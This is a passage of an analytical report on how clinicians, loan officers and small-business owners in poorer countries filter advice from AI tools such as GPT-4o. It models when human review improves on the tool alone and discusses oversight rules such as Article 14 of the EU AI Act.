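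Antibiotic prescribing for fever shows how much the support around a tool can matter. In the 2025 Kenyan trial, Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a temperature of at least 38 °C when they had the tool and 79% when they did not. They suggest that the habit may be too ingrained, or that the group of 315 patients may be too small to show a change. The Tanzanian tablet programme cut antibiotic prescribing sharply, but it also brought new tests, regular mentoring and dashboards. Strong prescribing habits can therefore change, but an on-screen message alone may not be enough to change them.

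### Explanations that rest on contrasts between studies

Users may accept advice to add something more readily than advice to remove it. Kenyan clinicians seemed to add drugs more easily than they corrected plans, and Rwandan nurses who overrode the tablet computer's treatment advice almost always gave more medicine than it recommended. In Nigeria, physicians found that revised plans were slightly less likely to lack a needed medicine, but no less likely to include an incorrect or unnecessary one.

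Advice to add something usually agrees with habit. Clinicians who are used to prescribing will find it natural to prescribe more, so we cannot separate the two explanations with these cases. The Nigerian workers also ordered fewer malaria tests after the feedback, which shows that they would remove something when advised to. A proper test would randomly vary whether the same correction was presented as an addition or a removal, such as "add a malaria test before treatment" or "remove the malaria drug until a test is positive".

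Automatic delivery is also hard to judge. OpenAI says that the 2024 version of AI Consult had limited uptake because clinicians had to interrupt the visit to ask for help, although they were using it in 47% of visits by the third quarter of that year. The automatic version reached every visit. Clinicians accepted wrong advice at almost the same rate with both versions (58% and 60%), but they accepted right advice 25% of the time with the first and 78% with the second. The rates for right advice are hard to compare because the audit counted helpful advice only if it reduced a risk already in the notes, while the trial counted any partial response to a red alert.

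Korom and colleagues found that automatically delivered alerts also had little effect until Penda fixed the software and began coaching its staff.

No study in the table randomized people to advice on request or automatic advice. The Colombian trial came closest by randomizing when committees saw a credit score. Committees decided a similar share of applications either way, and default rates were also similar. Timing may matter more in medicine. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, Liu and colleagues' review of 52 clinical studies found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. This comparison, too, is between studies, and those using one arrangement may have had easier cases or better tools.

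### Stronger and weaker business owners in Kenya

Researchers can test whether the same tool affects stronger and weaker users differently, even though they can't quickly make randomly chosen users more skilled. Otis and colleagues did this with 640 owners of small businesses, such as farms, restaurants and internet cafés, recruited through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The median owner was 26 and had been in business for a year.

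Half the owners, chosen at random, could ask a GPT-4 adviser questions on WhatsApp, and it typically replied with three to five suggestions. The others received business guides from the International Labour Organization. The researchers then tracked sales and profits for about two months.

Access to the adviser had no clear average effect, but results differed between weaker and stronger businesses. Among owners whose businesses had been below the median before the trial, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than those without it, while among owners above the median, those with the adviser did about 15% better. The researchers had planned this comparison in advance. In their online appendix, Otis and colleagues correct for having tested several effects and report p-values of 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain. The harm to weaker businesses is therefore better established than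 the benefit to stronger ones.

The weaker owners did not ask obviously worse questions. Both groups sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics, and a statistical model could not distinguish the groups by their questions or by the adviser's answers.

Weaker and stronger owners made different changes to their businesses. In the control group, 39% of the weaker owners' reports mentioned discounts or advertising. With the adviser, the share was about 12 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1 to 23). Stronger owners more often described changes specific to their business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, gives the examples of a cybercafé owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who sold cold sodas to waiting customers.

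If this explanation is right, the weaker owners made both errors, following generic suggestions that hurt their businesses and passing over better ones from the same adviser.

However, the explanation is less certain than the result. The 2024 draft attributed the losses to weaker owners asking for help with harder tasks. The published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, instead attributes the split to which advice the owners chose to carry out. Both explanations came from exploring the messages and survey answers after the fact. Nobody independently rated the suggestions, and whether a discount is good advice can depend on the shop, for example on whether it has unsold stock. Weaker owners may also have cut prices because they couldn't afford gaming accessories, in which case the difference was due to their means as much as their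 judgement.

The trial randomized access to the adviser, so the difference between owners with and without access in each half of the sample is a fair estimate of the adviser's effect. It did not randomize skill, and owners of weaker businesses probably differed in other ways, such as savings and location. David Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that owners need expertise to benefit from AI advice, and that human coaches may help those who lack it.

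Among clinicians, selectivity was 29 points for the dermatology doctors studied by Chanda and colleagues, 18 for the Kenyan clinical officers and 4 for the Nigerian health workers. The doctors had the longest training, but the Kenyan and Nigerian workers both hold three-year diplomas, so length of training is unlikely to explain the gap between those two groups. The tools and tasks also differed, and the uncertainty range for the Kenyan figure includes 29. Greater skill could also make people reject more good advice. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes an essay in the medical journal JAMA reporting that algorithm aversion is strongest among highly trained experts, including physicians.

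### How human-AI teams perform in richer countries

Reviews that draw mainly on richer countries consistently find that people do better with AI than without it, but often no better than the AI alone. In the 52 studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed, AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians using AI outperformed both unaided clinicians and the AI alone less often than expected. Medical Economics reports that, overall, clinician-AI teams did not outperform the AI alone.

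*Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) reanalyses 8,723 judgements from six clinical settings and finds the same order in each: the model alone did best, followed by assisted clinicians, then unassisted ones. How far assisted clinicians fell short of the model varied. For melanoma, when the AI gave no explanations, the shortfall was about a quarter of the size of their gain over unassisted clinicians, and barely distinguishable from zero. When the AI explained its predictions, the shortfall was nearly half the size of the gain and unlikely to be due to chance.

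The benefit to clinicians is not always clear either. *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer* pooled 23 studies and found that clinicians detected 79% of cancers with AI and 66% without it. They also correctly cleared a larger share of people who had no cancer (87% against 82%), but the overall difference in accuracy was not statistically significant.

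The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 106 experiments, many outside medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports the meta-analysis's results in standardised units, where 0.2 is conventionally a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person or the AI alone. The combination scored 0.54 lower than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and 0.46 higher than the person alone when the person was stronger.

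Some algebra helps to explain this. As before, let a person alone be right with probability *h* and a tool with probability *a*, and let *R* and *W* be the person's chances of adopting contrary advice that is right or wrong. Under the same assumptions:

team's gain over the tool alone = *h* × (1 − *a*) × (1 − *W*) − (1 − *h*) × *a* × (1 − *R*)

The first term counts the tool's mistakes that the person catches, and the second counts the correct advice that the person refuses. If the person is right 50% of the time and the tool 80%, and the person adopts 78% of correct advice and 60% of wrong advice, as in the Kenyan trial, the two together are right about 75% of the time. That is about 25 percentage points better than the person alone and 5 points worse than the tool alone.

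If the person is right 80% of the time and the tool 60%, with the same acceptance rates, the team is right only 70% of the time, which is worse than the person alone. To break even, the person could adopt at most about 29% of the wrong advice. Stronger people usually gained in the experiments, so they probably filtered advice better than in this example. This fits the account that stronger business owners chose better suggestions.

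### Do poor settings differ in kind?

Filtering seems to differ between the two groups of countries only in degree. The two clearest figures from poor settings are 18 points in Kenya and 4 in Nigeria, compared with about 14 across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled. Weak filtering is common in both groups, and researchers have measured it too rarely in poor countries to say that it is reliably weaker there.

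Physicians elsewhere also leave good advice unused. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) reports a randomized study in which physicians left many of an LLM's appropriate recommendations out of their answers. If they had included every recommendation the model made, their answers would have scored higher than both the ones they gave and the model's own. Accepting all the advice would have worked less well for the Nigerian workers, who did better on prescriptions by choosing which advice to follow.

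Access to an LLM helped doctors far more in Pakistan than in a similar US trial, perhaps because a good tool has more to add where clinicians start from a lower level. Even with access to it, the Pakistani doctors scored below the model alone, which matches the pattern in richer countries. The loan officers in Zhejiang seem to have outperformed their AI, perhaps because they had information about borrowers that the AI lacked. Most of the other trials did not test the tool alone.

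Rich countries have the same gap in evidence on outcomes. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies published between 2015 and 2025, found that most measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

The clearest difference in kind between the resource-poor cases and reader studies in rich countries is that people who accept advice may be unable to act on it. Mexican farmers had to find cash before sowing, many Tanzanian clinics ran out of malaria drugs, and parents of children with dangerously low oxygen often could not get them to a hospital. In a reader study, a doctor who agrees with the AI only has to change an answer on a screen.

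## What the trials imply for human oversight as a safety mechanism

To make a machine safe, many regulators rely on a person who can overrule it. Their rules mostly describe what this reviewer must be able to do, while the trials measured what reviewers do in practice.

### What the rules require

The best-known rule is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. The European Commission's consolidated text, *Article 14*, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any situation, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on the output, which the article calls automation bias. The article doesn't mention under-reliance or set how many mistakes a reviewer has to catch.

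These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. It also softened a separate duty on AI literacy, so companies must support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee a particular level of it. The planted-error trial in Lahore suggests that even a 20-hour course would not have been enough.

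*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) points out that automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act names, and that the Act's legislative history does not explain why. It also argues that the causes of the bias do not match the way the Act divides responsibility between the companies that build a system and those that use it. For example, a developer controls how advice looks on the screen but not how many patients are waiting while a nurse reads it, which the clinic controls.

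In its guidance on large multimodal models, which can take in images as well as text, the World Health Organization recommends training health workers to avoid automation bias. It also asks governments to require independent audits after a model's release, with results for each type of user. It warns that clinicians who hand routine work to computers may lose the skill to challenge an algorithm, and that for some diagnoses there may be no test to confirm the model's answer. A clinic without a laboratory can confirm even fewer of those answers.

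India's central bank has proposed similar rules for lenders. The Reserve Bank of India's draft *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026) covers the models that commercial banks and other lenders use. The bank released the draft on 24 June and took comments until 24 July, according to DSCI (2026), an Indian industry body for data security. DSCI says lenders would need a "kill switch" that turns an AI system off at once, and people who can override or suspend the system. Reviewers would have to understand how the model works and how to operate it, and lenders would have to account for automation bias and decision fatigue when designing the review. ThePrint's *A human firmly in the loop* (2026) reports that the lender's board would be responsible for decisions made with AI.

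### Two conditions for review to help

A reviewer's freedom to say no is only useful if the refusals fall mostly on wrong advice. How large an advantage they need depends on how good the tool and the reviewer are. Suppose a person sees the tool's advice and either accepts it or falls back on their own judgement, and let:

- *e* be the share of advice that is wrong
- *b* and *g* be the acceptance rates for wrong ("bad") and right ("good") advice
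- *h* and *k* be the person's own error rates when the advice is wrong and when it is right (*h* was the chance of being right in earlier formulas, but here it is an error rate)

The tool alone is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and the person alone in *eh* + (1 − *e*)*k*. For the person with the tool:

error rate = *e* × [*b* + (1 − *b*)*h*] + (1 − *e*)(1 − *g*)*k*

The first term covers errors that follow wrong advice, whether the person accepts the advice or rejects it and is still wrong. The second covers errors the person makes by rejecting correct advice.

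Comparing these error rates gives two conditions. Review beats the tool alone if:

*e*(1 − *b*)(1 − *h*) > (1 − *e*)(1 − *g*)*k*

The left side is the tool's mistakes that the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the mistakes that the reviewer adds. The person does better with the tool than without it if:

(1 − *e*)*gk* > *eb*(1 − *h*)

Here the left side is the person's mistakes that the tool corrects, and the right side is the mistakes that the tool causes.

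A reviewer with zero selectivity accepts right and wrong advice equally often. In that case *b* equals *g*, the two conditions become exact opposites, and the reviewer and tool together can't beat both the tool alone and the unaided person. Their combined performance always lies between the two, so if the tool is better than the reviewer, adding the reviewer makes decisions worse.

The formulas assume that whether clinicians accept advice doesn't depend on whether their own judgement is right. This is unrealistic, and the formulas could overstate or understate the value of review as a result. Suppose clinicians refuse 20 of 100 pieces of correct advice and are themselves wrong 37% of the time. If refusal is unrelated to being wrong, about 7 of the 20 refusals end in a mistake. If clinicians refuse correct advice only when their own answer is wrong, all 20 do. But clinicians who know the right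 answer are probably also better at rejecting wrong advice, which would make review more useful than the formulas suggest.

### An illustration with Kenyan figures

The 2024 audit at Penda Health gives rough values for all five quantities. About 8% of GPT-4o's answers were potentially harmful, and clinicians adopted 58% of the harmful advice and about 25% of the helpful advice. Reviewers had a safety concern with 37% of the original notes, which can stand in for both *h* and *k*. The table shows the error rate the formula gives for these values and for some other reviewers.

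| Reviewer | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted | Errors per 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician without the tool | – | – | 37 |
| Acceptance rates from the 2024 audit | 58% | 25% | 31 |
| Same, but rejects all wrong advice | 0% | 25% | 28 |
| Acceptance rates from the 2025 red alerts | 60% | 78% | 13 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 100% | 8 |

At the audit's rates, the tool lowers the error rate from 37% to about 31%. Most of the remaining errors come from under-reliance, with clinicians rejecting correct advice in about 26 of every 31. A clinician who spotted all the wrong advice would still be wrong in 28% of cases. Accepting correct advice as often as clinicians did in the 2025 trial would help far more, lowering the error rate to 13%, but that estimate is optimistic because the trial's 78% acceptance rate includes partial compliance.

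The audit's own counts give a slightly less favourable result. Agweyu and colleagues found that clinicians continued with a risky plan in 420 of the 1,469 visits, adopted harmful advice in 67, and introduced a new risk unrelated to the tool in another 13. Together these make up about 500 visits, or 34%, if every partly reduced risk counts as solved. The figure is higher than 31% partly because the formula assumes that correct advice always addresses the clinician's mistake, whereas GPT-4o offered no helpful guidance in 58 of the 420 visits.

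### Why 8% is not the error rate of an autonomous tool

The 8% in the last row of the table is the share of comments on a clinician's notes that contained harmful advice. It doesn't measure the share of patients GPT-4o would have treated wrongly, so it doesn't show that Penda should have let GPT-4o decide alone.

In the 58 visits without helpful guidance, the comments were harmless but missed the problem. Counting those visits as errors raises the error rate from 8% to about 12%. A tool that had to choose one diagnosis and one prescription for every patient could make many more errors. It would also need somebody to take the history and examine the patient. In Nigeria, the LLM's advice on tests was better when a physician had done both.

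Other differences could make an autonomous tool look better than the 8% suggests. Many of the major safety concerns arose because GPT-4o had endorsed a mistake in the clinician's notes, and a tool working alone would have no clinician's mistake to repeat. The 8% and the 37% also measure different things, and some of the notes were unfinished when the clinician asked for advice. Nobody has tested GPT-4o as the sole decision-maker in these clinics, so the table shows how acceptance rates affect the result but not whether to remove the clinician.

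### The case against relying on a reviewer

The best-known critique of oversight rules is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022). It surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and concludes that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect. Green argues that the policies therefore do harm, because a human reviewer makes a flawed tool look acceptable. An agency can adopt the tool without fixing it, and when something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer.

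Green proposes oversight by institutions instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show evidence that any human review it proposes works. The public could then examine and approve that justification before the agency adopts the tool. Discussing the AI Act, Walter (2023) similarly argues that humans should monitor AI only where there is proof that their monitoring prevents harm in the case at hand.

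The trials support the first part of this critique better than the second. Neither the Kenyan clinicians nor the Nigerian health workers reliably filtered out bad advice. But whether a flawed tool does harm depends on how often it is wrong. At the acceptance rates for the red alerts, a tool does more good than harm for a clinician who is wrong 37% of the time as long as the tool is wrong in less than about 43% of cases. For a clinician who is wrong only 10% of the time, the limit is about 13%. A mediocre tool can therefore help a weak clinician and harm a strong one, even if both filter its advice equally well.

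No trial has compared Green's institutional oversight with ordinary human review. His proposal also needs agencies with enough staff to assess evidence and a public that can examine it. Places with few clinicians may lack both.

### What a reviewer can still add

One argument for human review is that reviewers know things the tool doesn't. The loan officers in Zhejiang, who talked with each borrower, earned the lender an estimated 9% more than the AI's recommendations would have. Agweyu and colleagues describe a Kenyan clinician who overrode a potentially unsafe recommendation, then made the correct diagnosis and referral. Such private information lowers *h* in the formula, because the person is right in just those cases where the tool is wrong. The argument is good where reviewers have this information, but weak where they see only what the tool sees.

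Another argument for human oversight is that a harmed patient needs someone who can explain the decision and answer for it, which a clinician can do in a way that software cannot. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, questions whether having a person look at the output is enough to preserve accountability. The red alerts show why this is a fair question, since a clinical officer who follows an unsafe alert has done what most colleagues did, and holding that officer alone responsible would do little to prevent the next case. The Indian draft avoids this problem by making the lender's board responsible.

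Defenders can also argue that review is meant to stop rare disasters, so it may be worthwhile even if it adds errors overall. In the illustration, a reviewer with the audit's rates corrects about 21 of the tool's mistakes in 1,000 cases and adds about 255, so review would reduce total harm only if the corrected mistakes were on average more than 12 times as harmful as the added ones. With the red-alert rates, the threshold falls to just under 4 times. That is plausible if clinicians are especially good at spotting dangerous advice, but the 2025 trial had too few unsafe alerts (42) to show whether they were.

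As a group, reviewers might also protect patients even if each one misses most mistakes. Clinicians did not follow 17 of the 42 unsafe alerts. At that rate, if the same fault affected ten patients with ten different clinicians who each decided independently, the chance that at least one would reject the advice would be over 99%. Someone could then fix the tool or use the kill switch. But clinicians also rejected 206 safe alerts, so only 17 of the 223 rejections concerned unsafe advice. To find the fault, somebody would have to collect the rejections and look for a pattern.

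### Stronger models and weaker vigilance

The Kenyan and Nigerian trials used GPT-4o and o1-mini. Far stronger models have since replaced these, so the share of wrong advice (*e*) is probably lower now. That alone would prevent only some of the clinicians' errors. If *e* fell from 8% to 1% and clinicians still accepted advice at the rates they did for the red alerts, their error rate would fall from about 13% to 9%, and nearly all of the remaining errors would come from rejecting correct advice.

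A more accurate tool is also harder for a reviewer to improve on. When the tool is wrong in 8% of cases, a reviewer who catches every mistake still has to accept more than 85% of the correct advice to do better than the tool alone. When the tool is wrong in 1% of cases, that threshold rises to 98%. The remaining mistakes are also likely to be subtle ones that people would make themselves, which raises *h* and leaves less for a reviewer to correct.

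Reviewers may also become less alert as harmful answers become rarer. A Penda clinician who used AI Consult 28 times a week would have received about two harmful answers a week at the audit's rate, but only about one a month at a rate of 1%. It is hard to keep looking for errors that rare, and the radiologists who saw ten correct suggestions before a wrong one did badly on it.

On average, this loss of vigilance would add few errors. If clinicians accepted all the wrong advice from a tool that errs in 1% of cases, their overall error rate would rise by only about a quarter of a percentage point. The greater danger is that, after clinicians have stopped checking, the same model repeats a mistake, such as a wrong dose for a common drug, in every clinic that uses it.

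### Testing reviewers before and after deployment

A clinic or lender that relies on human review can first test that review by planting errors in the advice, as the Lahore team did. To estimate an acceptance rate of about 60% to within ten percentage points, the test needs roughly 90 decisions on wrong advice, or 30 clinicians with three planted errors each. At the rate of unsafe alerts in the 2025 Kenyan trial, physicians would have to review more than 2,000 alerts from live care to find 90 unsafe ones. Both figures are minimums because decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike.

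The test should also include correct advice, or a clinician who rejects everything would pass. Planted errors can be easier or harder to spot than real ones. Taking the planted errors from the tool's own record, such as the 115 harmful answers in the Kenyan audit, would reduce this problem. Planting errors in the care of real patients would be unethical, but a test could follow the Nigerian design, in which health workers planned care for real patients and a physician then treated them.

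A test before deployment can't show how people behave after a year of mostly good advice, so *b* and *g* have to be measured in use. This means having independent experts rate a random sample of the advice and then checking what the user did with it. The Kenyan studies show that this is feasible in a busy clinic network. The main cost is the experts' time, as the advice cost only about half a US cent per visit in the audit. Agweyu and colleagues think that monitoring should be standard practice but doubt that developers and clinics will do it unless regulators require it.

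These two remedies would show whether review works, but there is no direct evidence yet that either makes decisions safer. Their effect depends heavily on how managers use the numbers, since a ranking based on acceptance alone, like Penda's, encourages staff to follow wrong advice as well as right.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

Field evidence is mixed on whether asking people to commit to an answer before they see advice protects them from wrong advice. Evaluators at the Asian microlender who decided first made better final decisions than either they or the algorithm made alone. The Nigerian health workers also wrote a full plan first, but they were still poor at telling good advice from bad. The Colombian trial did randomize whether committees decided before or after seeing the score, but those that decided first rarely changed their decisions, and it was unclear whether changing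 them would have been better.

Deciding first may also make people cling to their own mistakes, which is harmful where most advice is right. In the illustration with the red-alert rates, if acceptance of right advice drops by ten percentage points, errors rise by 3.4 per 100 cases. Rejecting all wrong advice would prevent only 3.0. Deciding first is therefore a better safeguard when the tool is often wrong or the reviewer is usually right.

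### Explanations that make wrong advice more convincing

Explanations are supposed to help reviewers find flaws in a tool's reasoning, but Green warns that they can also increase trust in wrong advice. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found signs of both effects in a randomized experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases with scans. One group worked alone, and the other three saw GPT-4's answer in different formats.

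| Format of the advice | GPT-4's first answer correct | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) | Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 65% | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

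The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was right or wrong. When GPT-4's first answer was wrong, radiologists who saw a ranked list gave that answer at least twice as often as the other radiologists did. The researchers had thought a list might help, because doctors learn to consider several diagnoses to avoid fixing on one too early. Perhaps the alternatives made the first entry look as if it had been chosen after careful comparison.

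Step-by-step reasoning produced the best results, partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps, but it did not make radiologists noticeably better at rejecting wrong diagnoses. When Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where all three formats were equally right or wrong, the step-by-step format had no significant advantage, although that comparison excluded the cases where the formats could differ most. The figures for wrong diagnoses come from only four to seven cases per format, and some radiologists would have made the same mistakes without GPT-4.

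Explanations therefore need testing like any other part of the tool. The field trials suggest that they help most when the reviewer has facts to check them against, as the microlender's evaluators did. A clinician with few ways to check an explanation may find it more useful to have a rating from a source other than the tool, like the traffic lights in the later Lahore trial.

### A second reviewer

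For systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces, Article 14 requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for police and border control. Two reviewers catch more mistakes than one, but they also block more correct advice. If each independently accepts 60% of wrong advice and 78% of correct advice, both accept 36% of the wrong advice and 61% of the correct advice. In the illustration, letting either reviewer veto advice would raise the error rate from about 13% to 18%.

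The rule makes sense for identification, where acting on a false match can get an innocent person arrested and a missed match often matters less. It suits medicine less well, because failing to treat a sick child can be as harmful as giving the wrong treatment. Two reviewers are also rarely independent. A senior doctor who sees that a colleague has already approved the advice may check it less carefully, and the two may share training and habits.

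A cheaper arrangement would send a case to a second person only when the first refuses the advice. In the 2025 Kenyan trial, this would have required a second review of 232 of the 1,000 red alerts, and the advice was safe in 206 of those 232. A supervisor on the phone could get clinicians to use some of that safe advice without slowing down other visits. The arrangement would not catch the 25 unsafe alerts that clinicians followed, so accepted advice would still need random checks. None of the Kenyan or Nigerian trials tested such an arrangement, and many rural clinics have no supervisor to call.
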